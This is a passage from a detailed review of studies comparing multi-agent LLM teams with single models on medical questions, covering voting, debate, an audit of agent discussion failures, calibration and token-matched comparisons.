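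Cai and colleagues call this "ensemble degradation" and recommend one good model over a team, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The adaptive team included models clearly weaker than GPT-oss-20b, and one of the five, Gemma3-27B, averaged only 2.89 on the ten-point scale. A clinic with a good model therefore has reason not to let worse ones outvote it, but several copies of GPT-oss-20b might still have done better than one. Outside medicine, GPT-4 had gained from discussion with weaker models in ReConcile, so the method of combining answers probably matters too.

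### Requests with several parts

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) describes a Korean-language system for patients who ask several things at once about a new health report, such as how their blood pressure has changed, whether to worry and what to do about it. One model identifies the parts of the question and sends each to an agent with its own instructions and reference documents. The agents work in parallel without conferring, and another model merges their answers.

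A test reported in October 2026 compared single-agent and multi-agent versions of a system on 120 requests, each with two to four parts, about five synthetic health records. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the answers from zero to two. The single-agent version averaged 1.695 and the multi-agent version 1.797, a gain of 0.103 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.193, p = 0.027). Three other models gave the multi-agent version similar or larger leads, up to 0.186.

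However, the single agent handled only one part of each question, which the system chose, and it had only the instructions and documents for that part. In the blood pressure example, it might look up the readings but never give the advice. The single-agent version covered only about a third of the roles that the questions required. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of answering every part of a question, and one agent with all the instructions and documents might do that just as well. Kim, Lee and Cheon did not test such an agent, though they call for more controlled comparisons.

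The detailed grades fit this explanation. The multi-agent answers were more useful and more consistent, and they covered each part of the request better. They were not safer, and only one of the four graders found them more accurate with numbers. Serious errors occurred in 18 of the single-agent answers and 16 of the multi-agent ones. The multi-agent version invented fewer numbers (two instead of six) but got the direction of a trend wrong four times, which the single agent never did.

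The gap of only 0.1 points looks surprisingly small, given how little of each question the single agent could address. This is partly because coverage of the request is one of seven scoring criteria and counts for about 13% of the total, so an accurate answer to part of a question can still score well.

Two human raters also preferred the multi-agent answer, in 67% and 68% of comparisons. They were quality-assurance staff at the company that developed the system, and neither had clinical training. The multi-agent answers were a third longer, which may have influenced them. For the 22 requests where the two answers were similar in length, one rater preferred the multi-agent answer 13 times and the other 11 times, which is no different from chance. The extra agents raised the cost from about 1 cent to 2 cents per request and the average time from 14.7 to 19.2 seconds.

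### The pooled estimate

Zhu, Li and colleagues also carried out a meta-analysis, combining 30 comparisons from eight studies into one estimate. The odds ratio was 2.22 in favour of multi-agent systems, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 3.74. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If a single model answers 60% of questions correctly, its odds are 1.5, and multiplying them by 2.22 gives a score of 77% for the team. The ends of the interval give 66% and 85%, so the benefit could be modest or very large.

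All eight studies used medical knowledge questions, including those on the Chilean licensing exam, so the objection that exams are the wrong test still applies to the estimate. The estimate also seems to conflict with the retests on exam questions, where the gains over a well-prompted single model were small or absent.

The choice of comparisons probably explains much of the conflict. Zhu, Li and colleagues found that only five of the eight studies used the same base model for the team and the single model, five gave both the same tools and documents, and three did both. One of the other studies compared plain GPT-3.5 with a team that could look up facts in a medical database. GPT-3.5 scored 61.9% on questions related to Alzheimer's disease and the team scored 74.8%, but that gain may come entirely from the database.

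The assessment lists four studies as having equal token budgets and the other four as not reporting this. The rating of the first four is doubtful, because they include the Chilean exam study, in which MDAgents made about 21 calls per question and most of the single-model methods made one. The assessors may have meant the limit on each call. None of their criteria covers whether the single model had a vote over repeated answers, a baseline that has often eliminated the teams' advantage on exam questions. None of the eight studies reported whether its researchers had tuned the prompts on the test questions.

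To check whether any single result had a large effect on the estimate, the researchers recalculated it 30 times, leaving out a different comparison each time. The odds ratio stayed between 2.16 and 2.40, and it rose the most when they removed the Chilean study, whose gain was smaller than the pooled estimate. This check can reveal an outlier, but it can't correct a weakness that many of the comparisons share, such as an underpowered baseline. Six comparisons come from one study of a neurology board exam and six from another study, so removing one comparison still leaves five from the same study with the same design.

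Reviews can also overstate the benefit of teams through the studies they select. Spieser and colleagues gave priority to studies that reported an improvement over a single agent, so their review can't show how often a team helps. It is a useful guide to what researchers have built, and it puts the token use of multi-agent systems at 15 to 50 times that of a single model.

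## Voting without discussion, and audits of what agents say, 2025 to 2026

A team can beat a single model in two ways. Its members may make different mistakes, so pooling their answers can cancel out some of the errors even without discussion. They may also correct one another's mistakes through discussion. Most tests of medical teams mix the two effects, but some studies since 2025 have looked at them separately.

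### Pooling five models' diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave 2,133 written cases to five models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors solve teaching cases. Each model listed its five most probable diagnoses in order, and no model saw another's list. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) had tested the same approach on 200 cases from the platform.

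The program matched each diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that groups synonyms, so that different names for the same disease would count together. Word-for-word matching worked for 78% of the models' diagnoses, and the program assigned the others to the entry closest in meaning.

A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a model's list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. If one model puts sarcoidosis first, another lymphoma and a third histoplasmosis, but all three put tuberculosis second, tuberculosis gets 1.5 points and the others get 1 each. Tuberculosis then tops the pooled list even though no model ranked it first. The program also weighted each model's points by its record on a fifth of the cases, and a model gained the most weight by being right when the others were wrong. The other four-fifths served as the test.

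Individually, the models listed the right diagnosis in 46% to 66% of cases. The pooled list had it in the top five more often than any single model's list did, both overall and in each of the five most common specialties. The pool also beat every model when only the top three diagnoses counted. When only the first counted, it beat four of the models and roughly tied with the best one.

This pattern makes sense because a disease can reach the top five if one or two models list it, but it must outscore the most popular wrong answer to come first. Pooling is therefore most useful to a doctor who wants a list of possibilities. For a single answer, the best model alone did about as well as pooling with a fifth of the calls.

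Zöller and colleagues did not test five lists from the best model alone, pooled in the same way, so some of the gain may come from having five attempts rather than five different models. They mention self-consistency only as something to try later. The models are also old, and stronger ones leave fewer misses for pooling to correct.

The models made fairly similar mistakes. Two models agreed on the first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. Adding one physician's list of diagnoses improved every model's results, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. A weaker member can evidently help a team if its mistakes differ enough from those of the other members.

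People share mistakes too. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI help were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 75.6% of the time.

### When a vote beats its best member

Take 100 yes-or-no questions and three models. Model A gets 80 right, and models B and C get 70 each. The majority differs from A only when B and C both disagree with it, so the vote's score is

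80 + (A wrong, B and C right) − (A right, B and C wrong)

If the errors are independent, B and C are both right on 49% of A's 20 misses, which adds 9.8 correct answers, and both wrong on 9% of the 80 questions A got right, which removes 7.2. The vote scores 82.6, slightly better than A. If B and C instead have similar gaps in their knowledge, they might correct only 8 of A's misses and outvote A on 12 questions it got right. The vote would then score 76, although each model's own score is unchanged.

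The partners also have to be fairly good. If errors are independent, B and C improve on an 80% model only if each is right more than 67% of the time. For a 95% model, the threshold is 81%. This would explain why GPT-oss-20b did better alone than in a team with weaker models, and may partly explain why ReConcile's mixed team did badly in MedAgentBoard.

Open-ended diagnosis is kinder to voting than a yes-or-no test, because two wrong diagnoses are often different diseases and split the vote.

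### The same team before and after debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested the effect of discussion by having five copies of one model answer a question, then comparing a vote over their first answers with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. The study used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven tests. In some debates every agent read all the others' answers, in some each agent read only a few, and in some a central agent combined them.

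Across seven tests with Llama, a single answer averaged 62.0%, the vote averaged 72.4% and the best form of debate averaged 69.9%. With Qwen, a single answer averaged 72.1%, the vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting provides most of the gain that researchers usually credit to debate. But voting's lead with Qwen depends heavily on one set of arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%.

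The only medical test used the 272 professional medicine questions from MMLU. With Qwen, the vote scored 79.4% and every form of debate scored between 80.5% and 81.6%, a lead of three to six questions. With Llama, the vote scored 82.0% and no form of debate scored above 80.2%. The version with a central agent fell to 58.5% after five rounds, compared with 74.4% for a single answer. Debate may therefore score slightly higher than a vote on medical questions, but it can also score much lower.

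Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate should not help on average. In their model an agent holds a number of points for each possible answer, and it adds a point to an answer whenever another agent gives it. Suppose an agent has three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It hears from an agent just like itself, which gives the right answer 60% of the time. Its belief then rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 or falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, and the average is

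0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

The belief changes, but its expected value stays at 60%, a property that makes the process a martingale. The proof assumes that agents count one another's answers and ignore the reasons. An agent that can tell a good argument from a bad one would do better, so it matters whether the agents in medical teams examine what the others say.

### Six frameworks on newer models

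In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) checked the agents' messages as well as their final answers. Their method, MedAgentAudit, has the same lead author as MedAgentBoard. The team ran MedAgents, MDAgents, ReConcile, ColaCare, MAC and HealthcareAgent. In HealthcareAgent, a doctor agent analyses the case, other agents review it for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors, and a final agent answers.

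The study's 14,400 cases come from 600 questions, 100 from each of six datasets, which every framework answered with four base models. For the text questions, these were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the small Qwen3-8B, all of which reasoned before answering. Every agent in a team used the same base model, including in ReConcile, so the study tests discussion but provides little evidence about mixing models.

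The baseline was one zero-shot call to the same model. Added up over the four models, the numbers of correct answers were:

| Method | MedQA, of 400 | PubMedQA, of 400 | MedXpertQA, of 400 | All text, of 1,200 | All images, of 1,195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 361 | 303 | 162 | 826 | 939 |
| ColaCare | 360 | 301 | 178 | 839 | 940 |
| MedAgents | 362 | 301 | 172 | 835 | 920 |
| ReConcile | 358 | 301 | 165 | 824 | 939 |
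| MAC | 358 | 296 | 169 | 823 | 957 |
| MDAgents | 359 | 297 | 166 | 822 | 951 |
| HealthcareAgent | 348 | 271 | 160 | 779 | 902 |

ColaCare's lead on text is 13 answers out of 1,200, or 1.1 percentage points, which is well within the unpaired margin of error of about 3.7 points. Five of the six teams are effectively tied with a single model call. HealthcareAgent did worse by 47 answers, slightly more than the margin. Results on MedXpertQA, the hardest text set, weakly suggest a benefit. Five teams beat the single model there, ColaCare by 4 points, but that lead is within the margin for 400 answers, and half of it came from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone.

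Some of these teams collaborated little. MDAgents gave about 80% of the cases to a single agent because its moderator graded them as basic. MAC's agents went to a second round in only about 10% of cases. Both would therefore be expected to score close to the single model.

### How the audit defined failure

To find out what goes wrong in discussions, Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 logs of the teams at work and sampled 720. GPT-5.2 read each sampled log together with the correct answer and labelled every error it found, with a quotation as evidence. Two clinical experts then merged the labels into ten types of failure.

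The experts labelled another 360 logs without seeing each other's work. They found no type of failure missing from the list. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.65 for authority bias to 0.88 for two other types.

For the full study, Gemini 3 Flash acted as an automated auditor. At fixed points in each discussion, it answered yes or no to whether a particular failure had occurred, without affecting the discussion. Four of the failures bear most directly on whether agents examine one another's claims:

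| Failure | Share of cases | Cases with the failure | Cases checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats its initial view | 98.42% | 9,660 | 9,815 |
| The final step defers to authority | 28.76% | 2,893 | 10,056 |
| An agent reports an unsupported observation | 16.63% | 2,071 | 12,451 |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | 514 | 10,056 |

The totals differ because some checks don't apply to every framework. For example, ReConcile counts votes by formula, so it has no final step in which an agent could defer to authority. The totals exclude cases that MDAgents gave to a single agent. A case counts as a failure if the problem occurred even once, which raises the rates for frameworks with many steps.

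### What the rates can explain

The audit found repeated views in 99.0% of cases on MedQA, where the five audited teams got 89% of questions right, and in 98.5% on MedXpertQA, where they got 42% right. Because repetition occurred in nearly every case, it can't explain which answers were wrong. Repeating a view is also harmless when the view is correct and there is nothing to add. The high rate does support the narrower claim that discussion seldom brings in new evidence. The rate was still 87% when counted by individual check instead of by case.

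Unsupported observations are a more plausible cause of error. One agent mistook the label on a specimen in a pathology image for a surgical clamp and interpreted the image as an operation. It had chosen the right answer, but the other agents built on its description and the team unanimously chose a wrong one. The frequency of such errors depends heavily on the task and the base model. They occurred in 3.5% of MedQA cases and 36.1% of cases in VQA-RAD, a set of radiology images. On text questions, the rate was 1.1% with GPT-5.2 and 13.6% with Qwen3-8B.

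Authority bias means that the final agent accepts a claim because of who made it, or because it is long and full of jargon, without checking the case. Length and jargon must account for much of the bias, since MAC gives all its agents the same role and still had a rate of 25%. Zhu and colleagues report that the bias grows from 35% at the first summary to 69% at the third. But most discussions end after one round, so the later figures come from the minority of cases in which the agents kept disagreeing, which may have been harder from the start.

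Only the last row of the table involves a correct answer that the team had and then rejected. In one radiology case, one agent noticed that the ventricles of the brain were enlarged, two others read them as normal, and the summary gave the majority reading. A plain vote would have given the same wrong reading, so this failure is not an argument for voting over discussion. In the four frameworks where the auditor checked every case for suppression, the teams gave 2,585 wrong answers and the auditor found 481 cases of suppression, so it accounts for at most 19% of the errors.

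The audit has no matching count of discussions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers would need both counts to measure how discussion affects accuracy, or they could remove a faulty message and rerun the rest of the discussion. Comparing the frameworks also gives little sign that the most common faults reduce accuracy. MedAgents showed authority bias in 49% of cases and HealthcareAgent in 11%, yet MedAgents scored higher on both text and images.

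The audit casts doubt on the idea behind specialist roles. The auditor judged that agents had failed to use the knowledge of their assigned specialty in 42.73% of cases. In one case, MedAgents assigned the roles of radiologist, internist and surgeon to agents interpreting a slide of cervical tissue, which is a pathologist's job.

### How far to trust the auditor

Zhu and colleagues had clinicians check 400 of the auditor's decisions, 20 positive and 20 negative for each type of failure. Three clinicians judged each decision, and the majority decided. They rejected 48 of the 200 positive decisions, so about a quarter of the flagged failures they checked were false alarms. They upheld only 13 of the 20 positive decisions for authority bias and 13 of the 20 for unsupported observations. If the same proportion of all positive decisions for authority bias were correct, its rate would be about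 19% instead of 28.76%.

Among the 200 negative decisions, the clinicians found 6 failures that the auditor had missed. The paper's estimate that the auditor detects 96.5% of failures on average is based on a sample in which half the decisions were positive. In the actual discussions, the auditor flagged only 104 of every 1,000 steps for unsupported observations, and about 68 of those would be real failures. It passed the other 896. The clinicians checked 20 of the decisions it had passed for this type of failure and found 2 misses. At that rate, the auditor would miss about 90 failures per 1,000 steps, more than it caught. Two misses are too few for a firm estimate, but they show that the true failure rate could be higher than the published one as well as lower.

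The clinicians also often disagreed with each other, with agreement of only 0.48 for authority bias and 0.50 for suppressed minorities. Another concern is that Gemini 3 Flash audited itself as well as other models. It had the lowest rate of unsupported observations on images, 8.4% compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.2. It may read images better, but an auditor that misreads an image in the same way as the agent won't detect the error.

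### Can a team tell when it is wrong?

A team that is no more accurate than one model could still be worth using if it showed a doctor which answers to doubt. Martinez tested this in March 2026 with four specialist agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B, on questions chosen mainly because the agents disagreed about them.

The main measure was calibration error, the gap between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy. The program sorts answers into five bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If a system states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 54% of the time, its calibration error is 0.36.

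The framework adds a verification step to each specialist agent's answer. The agent turns its explanation into four factual questions, answers them without looking at the explanation, and then answers them again with it. The program lowers the agent's confidence in proportion to the share of answers that don't match. An agent that starts at 90% and whose answers differ on one of the four questions ends up at 67.5%. The team then chooses the answer whose agents have the highest total confidence.

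The results on 250 MedQA questions were:

| Set-up | Calls | Accuracy, % | Average confidence, % | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 1 | 54.4 | 89.9 | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist, verified | 4 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 4 | 57.2 | 90.5 | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists, verified | 16 | 59.2 | 56.9 | 0.091 | 0.630 |

Verification halved the calibration error of a single agent, while adding three more agents without verification barely changed it. Combining the two did best, and the improvement over the single unverified agent is too large to be chance. The ranking was the same on 250 MedMCQA questions, where the calibration error was 0.469 for one agent, 0.271 for one agent with verification, 0.433 for four agents without it, and 0.176 for four agents with it. However, adding verification to the team lowered its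 accuracy on those questions from 46.8% to 44.0%. An agent can be consistent about a false belief, and the method rewards that consistency.

A system can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the full team had stated 57% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been about 0.02, better than the 0.091 it achieved, but a doctor couldn't have used that confidence to judge which answers to trust. The ranking score (AUROC) is more useful because it measures how well a system gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The full team scored 0.630, only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and its 95% interval, 0.561 to 0.699, overlaps the single specialist's.

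The single-specialist baseline was also weak, because it was a lung specialist answering questions from all four fields. The four specialists averaged 57.2% working alone, the same score they got as a team without verification.

The study has no self-consistency baseline, although the size of the majority in such a vote measures confidence without extra computation. Martinez acknowledges that without this comparison at equal compute, the gains could come from the team, the verification or simply the use of sixteen calls.

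## Comparisons at equal cost, 2026

Like Martinez, most researchers have given the team more computation than the single model, so it is hard to tell whether teamwork produced the gain. In 2026, several groups ran medical teams and single-model methods on the same base models and recorded the resources that some of the methods used. No group gave every method the same number of tokens.

### Converting a discussion into samples

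Two methods that make the same number of calls can use very different amounts of computation, because later calls in a discussion reread what earlier calls wrote. MedAgents, with its 18 calls, shows how much this matters. Suppose that the question and its options take 200 tokens, and that each analysis, report or chain of thought takes 500. That is about the length of one answer from the small model that Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested in *From Conflict to Consensus*. Suppose also that short outputs, such as a vote or an answer letter, take 10 tokens each, and ignore the instructions in the prompts. If every expert approves the first report, the totals are:

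| Step | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experts | 2 | 400 | 20 |
| Analyses of the question | 5 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Analyses of the options | 2 | 5,400 | 1,000 |
| Summary report | 1 | 3,500 | 500 |
| Votes on the report | 7 | 3,500 | 70 |
| Final answer | 1 | 700 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 14,500 | 4,100 |

The team uses 18,600 tokens, two-thirds of which are one call's output being read by another call. An independent chain-of-thought sample reads 200 tokens and writes 500, so 18,600 tokens are enough for 26 samples. Tang and colleagues gave their self-consistency (SC) baseline five samples, which use less than a fifth of the team's tokens.

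The number of single-model samples that match the team's budget depends on how the budget is measured. At GPT-4o's prices, where an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the team's 18 calls are equivalent to only 14 samples, because ten of the calls produce almost no output. If only output tokens are counted, they are equivalent to eight. A budget in dollars could also be spent on a better base model. For example, o3-mini alone matched teams built on GPT-4o at a tenth of their cost.

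*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) directly measures how rereading affects token use, though not on medical exams. Using 23 small models, the study compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers. The debate wrote only 6% more tokens than the vote but used 3.4 times as many in total, including the tokens the agents read. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled. It beat a single answer by 6.6 points on MMLU, the general exam collection, but it did not beat the vote. On a test of common sense, the vote beat debate by 2.3 points.

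Rereading also leaves less room for reasoning when the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is small. With a 2,500-token window and a 250-token question, an independent sample has 2,250 tokens left for reasoning, while an agent that must also read two 500-token messages has 1,250. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) proves that SC does at least as well as debate under such a limit, provided that the messages don't raise the best accuracy the model could reach with ample room. The main argument for discussion is that messages do raise it, so the proof doesn't address that argument, but it still shows that a message has to help more than the reasoning it displaces. The study used windows of 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and current models have far larger ones, so on a short exam question the agents would become expensive long before they filled the window.

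A single model can also use extra tokens to write one longer answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a test in which one agent had ten times the usual output limit and instructions to try several approaches and check its work. On hard MMLU questions, three small models scored 66.7%, 70.0% and 46.7% with this method, using 600 to 1,600 tokens. Debates among copies of the same models scored 60.7%, 62.0% and 45.0%, using 17,000 to 29,000 tokens. On hard arithmetic, however, two of the three models did better with debate, one by about 15 points.

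### Voting, refining and MDAgents on one small model

The medical study with the most useful set of baselines comes from Wu and colleagues, whose main purpose was to test their own retrieval framework, MA-RAG. They ran the baselines on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its built-in reasoning switched off. The seven datasets included the full MedQA test set, the 4,183 development questions of MedMCQA and 490 questions from MedXpertQA. Token counts and times in this table are for MedXpertQA:

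| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA | Average of seven | Tokens written | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.1 | 61.3 | 16.1 | 55.4 | 514 | 5.6 |
| Few-shot CoT | 69.3 | 60.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | – | – |
| SC, 20 samples | 73.3 | 62.4 | 15.7 | 56.7 | 10,095 | 28.0 |
| MDAgents | 72.1 | 67.5 | 18.2 | 58.2 | 7,546 | 146.2 |
| Repeated self-refinement | 74.7 | 63.6 | 16.3 | 58.7 | – | – |

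SC gained 1.3 points over the direct answer, MDAgents 2.8 and repeated self-refinement 3.3. The MDAgents team appears to have beaten SC's vote, although SC used a third more tokens.

However, nearly all of MDAgents' lead over SC comes from two datasets. On MedExpQA, which has only 125 questions, its 4-point lead amounts to five questions. On MedMCQA, its lead of 5.1 points on more than 4,000 questions can't be chance, but it may well come from retrieval. Wu and colleagues group MDAgents with the methods that rely on the model's own knowledge, but their cost figures show that it uses eight retrieved documents per question. When they added retrieved documents to self-refinement, its MedMCQA score rose by 4.5 points and its MedQA score fell by 0.6. MDAgents likewise scored higher than SC on MedMCQA but 1.2 points lower on MedQA. On MedXpertQA, it scored practically the same as a single few-shot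 chain of thought.

Self-refinement's lead over SC is harder to explain away, because self-refinement had no documents and still won on all seven datasets. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all seven less than 2% of the time. The name is slightly misleading, though, because Wu and colleagues gave self-refinement the same settings as MA-RAG, without the search. In MA-RAG, the model writes eight answers, then reads them all and writes eight more, for up to eight rounds or until the answers agree, and a vote settles any remaining disagreement. If self-refinement followed that procedure, it was close to Society of Minds with eight identical agents. Its 2-point lead over SC would then be evidence that letting answers influence one another helps, whether or not the method counts as a team.

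Self-refinement probably used many tokens to gain its lead. If each of eight calls takes eight 500-token answers as input, one extra round uses 32,000 input tokens. The whole 20-sample vote uses about 14,000 tokens by the same accounting. Wu and colleagues give no token count for self-refinement, so readers cannot weigh its lead against the tokens it used.

The study gave self-consistency (SC) 20 samples per question so that it would write roughly as many tokens as MA-RAG, which wrote 12,762 per question on MedXpertQA. It recorded how many tokens MDAgents wrote but did not match that number to the other methods, and it did not report how many tokens any method read. MDAgents took about five times as long as SC.

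Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to score answers and had it choose the best of the same 20 samples, instead of taking a vote. This raised the average from 56.7% to 58.5%, slightly above MDAgents, without any discussion. The scoring model had an advantage over SC and MDAgents because it had been trained on thousands of questions from four of the seven benchmarks. Still, the right answer was often among the samples when the majority chose another one.

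### Ten teams in one codebase

*MedMASLab* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of unfairness, which is that researchers usually run each framework from its own code, with its own settings and way of reading answers. Qian and colleagues rebuilt ten team methods in one program, where every method calls the same copy of the base model with the same temperature and default output limit, and none uses outside tools. They tested the methods on eleven datasets of text, images and video, mainly with two small base models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6.

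The table gives the single-model baseline and six of the teams (percent correct). MDTeamGPT is another framework that imitates a hospital team meeting.

| Method | MedQA, Qwen | PubMedQA, Qwen | Average of eleven, Qwen | Average of eleven, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 52.8 | 68.0 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Society of Minds | 52.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 46.9 |
| ReConcile | 52.9 | 70.8 | 54.8 | 47.1 |
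| MDAgents | 52.3 | 68.0 | 56.8 | 47.9 |
| MedAgents | 56.7 | 71.0 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| MDTeamGPT | 56.1 | 79.4 | 56.2 | 48.0 |
| ColaCare | 54.9 | 71.4 | 57.3 | 49.9 |

With both base models, nine of the ten teams had a higher average than the single answer, so the gain is small but consistent. MedAgents' lead of 3.9 points on MedQA is about as large as the unpaired margin of error. ColaCare has the best average with both models. With Qwen, about two-thirds of its lead comes from images and video.

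The comparison omits the most important baseline, a vote among repeated answers from one model. Qian and colleagues list chain of thought and self-consistency (SC) among the methods in their program, but their main results include neither and compare every team with a single direct answer. In Wu and colleagues' test, which used a different small model, a 20-sample vote scored 2.2 points higher on MedQA than a single direct answer. Because Qian and colleagues' teams share a codebase, they can be compared with one another, but the results can't show that any of them beats a vote.

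Qian and colleagues did not limit how many tokens each team could use, but they recorded the totals. With LLaVA as the base model, MDAgents used about 150,000 tokens per MedQA question, nearly 100 times as many as with other models, because LLaVA was poor at following instructions and the agents failed to agree or to end the discussion. MDAgents scored 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for a single LLaVA answer. At 700 tokens each, more than 200 independent answers could have been generated with 150,000 tokens. With the other base models, MDAgents must have used only around 1,500 tokens, about two answers' worth, so there can't have been much discussion on most questions. That would explain why it scored about the same as a single answer on MedQA with Qwen.

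In a separate test, Qian and colleagues compared debates among general assistants with debates among agents assigned roles as medical specialists. The specialists used far more tokens, in some cases an average of 50,000 per question. They scored slightly higher than the general assistants on one set of image questions and lower on the video questions.

The shared program also showed how much scores can depend on the grading method. MDTeamGPT scored 79.4% on PubMedQA, the best of any team, when a language model judged the answers, but only 0.4% when a program searched for an answer letter in a standard format. Qian and colleagues used the language-model judge for their main results, which avoids penalizing teams for formatting. A judge cannot fix a related problem in ReConcile, because the team's vote itself needs answers in a fixed format. With a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, 75% of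 ReConcile's MedQA runs failed for that reason, compared with under 1% for the 7-billion version. Formatting failures may also explain ReConcile's chance-level score on pathology images in MedAgentBoard.

### Debate against a five-sample vote

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, did include SC. They tested three debate methods on 500 questions each from MedQA and MedMCQA, with five base models: Llama 3.1 8B, InternLM3-8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini. Averaged over the five models, the scores were:

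| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| CoT | 67.6 | 61.6 |
| SC, 5 samples | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| Society of Minds, 3 agents, 2 rounds | 70.5 | 62.8 |
| DMAD, 3 agents, 3 rounds | 67.7 | 61.0 |
| Angel-and-devil debate, 3 rounds | 58.5 | 53.6 |

Society of Minds beat SC on MedQA with all five base models, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. On MedMCQA it beat SC with three models and lost with two. The unpaired margin of error for any one model on 500 questions is almost 6 points. Because the models all answered the same questions, the five MedQA wins are also weaker evidence than wins on five separate sets of questions would be. This is still one of the better results for debate on a medical exam, because debate beat a vote with several base models.

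Li and colleagues recorded tokens and time, but they ran each method with the settings in its official code, so the methods did not use equal numbers of tokens. Three agents in two rounds use roughly 2.3 times as many tokens as five samples, enough for about eleven samples. It is uncertain whether six more samples would have closed the 2.3-point gap, because the first five improved on the direct answer by only half a point.

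The other two debates did worse. In DMAD, each agent reasons in a different way, for example by writing a short program. With the larger Qwen model, it scored 74.6% on MedQA, almost 4 points above SC, but with Llama it scored 59.0%, 6 points below SC. The angel-and-devil debate, which Smit and colleagues call Multi-Persona, scored about 9 points below a direct answer on each exam. It used the original instruction to disagree, so the result repeats Smit and colleagues' finding on newer models.

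Li and colleagues also tried mixing three different small models in one debate, which needs no extra calls. On MedMCQA, the mixed team scored 63.8% with the Society of Minds debate method, compared with 61.4% for the best team of identical small models. Mixing did not improve the scores of the other two debate methods on MedMCQA.

### No fixed token budget in medicine yet

No medical study yet seems to give every method the same token budget and vary only the method. Even Bokov and colleagues, who had asked for compute-matched controls, did not hold compute equal when they compared individual and joint opinions in their own benchmark. Eight base models wrote specialist opinions on 190 published hospital cases, then combined them into a joint report through rounds of review. The joint report scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, including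 factual grounding and coherent reasoning. But it took more computation to produce, because it also drew on every other specialist's opinion and on the review.

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) comes closest to an equal-budget test in medicine, though partly by accident. It reports token use for several methods that predict diagnoses from clinical notes, all running on Llama 3.1 70B. SC, which samples repeatedly from the same prompt, used about 19,000 tokens per note and scored barely higher than a single agent, which used 1,900. MedAgents and two other team methods used between 17,000 and 20,000 tokens and made what the paper describes as meaningful gains. Teams therefore beat repeated sampling with similar token use, which the paper attributes to the samples all coming from one prompt. This result supports giving agents different prompts more strongly than it supports discussion, because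 a majority vote among agents reached an F1 score of 85.8 with only 6,300 tokens. The paper's own framework, which calls for a further decision only when its specialists disagree, reached 87.5 with 15,500 tokens.

Researchers outside medicine have controlled budgets more strictly. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared voting and debate under the same maximum budget. Debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

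In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a whole team the same limit on reasoning tokens per question, at six levels from 100 to 10,000. Prompts did not count toward the limit, so teams could reread messages without using it up. The questions require linking several facts. Across four base models, a single agent averaged 41.8% with 1,000 tokens, while five kinds of team averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best teams nearly caught up. Teams did better at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, and a team working in sequence did better when the researchers masked or replaced 70% of the words in the context. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate also led by 3 to 5 points on one of the two datasets at every limit from 500 tokens up, but Gemini used less of its allowance when it worked alone,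 and prompting it to think longer removed much of that lead. The result may carry over to medical exams, because a licensing question is short enough for one model to read in full, and the agents' messages add no new evidence. It may not if pooling answers helps more on exams, where the fixed options make independent answers easy to combine, and Tran and Kiela did not test a plain majority vote.
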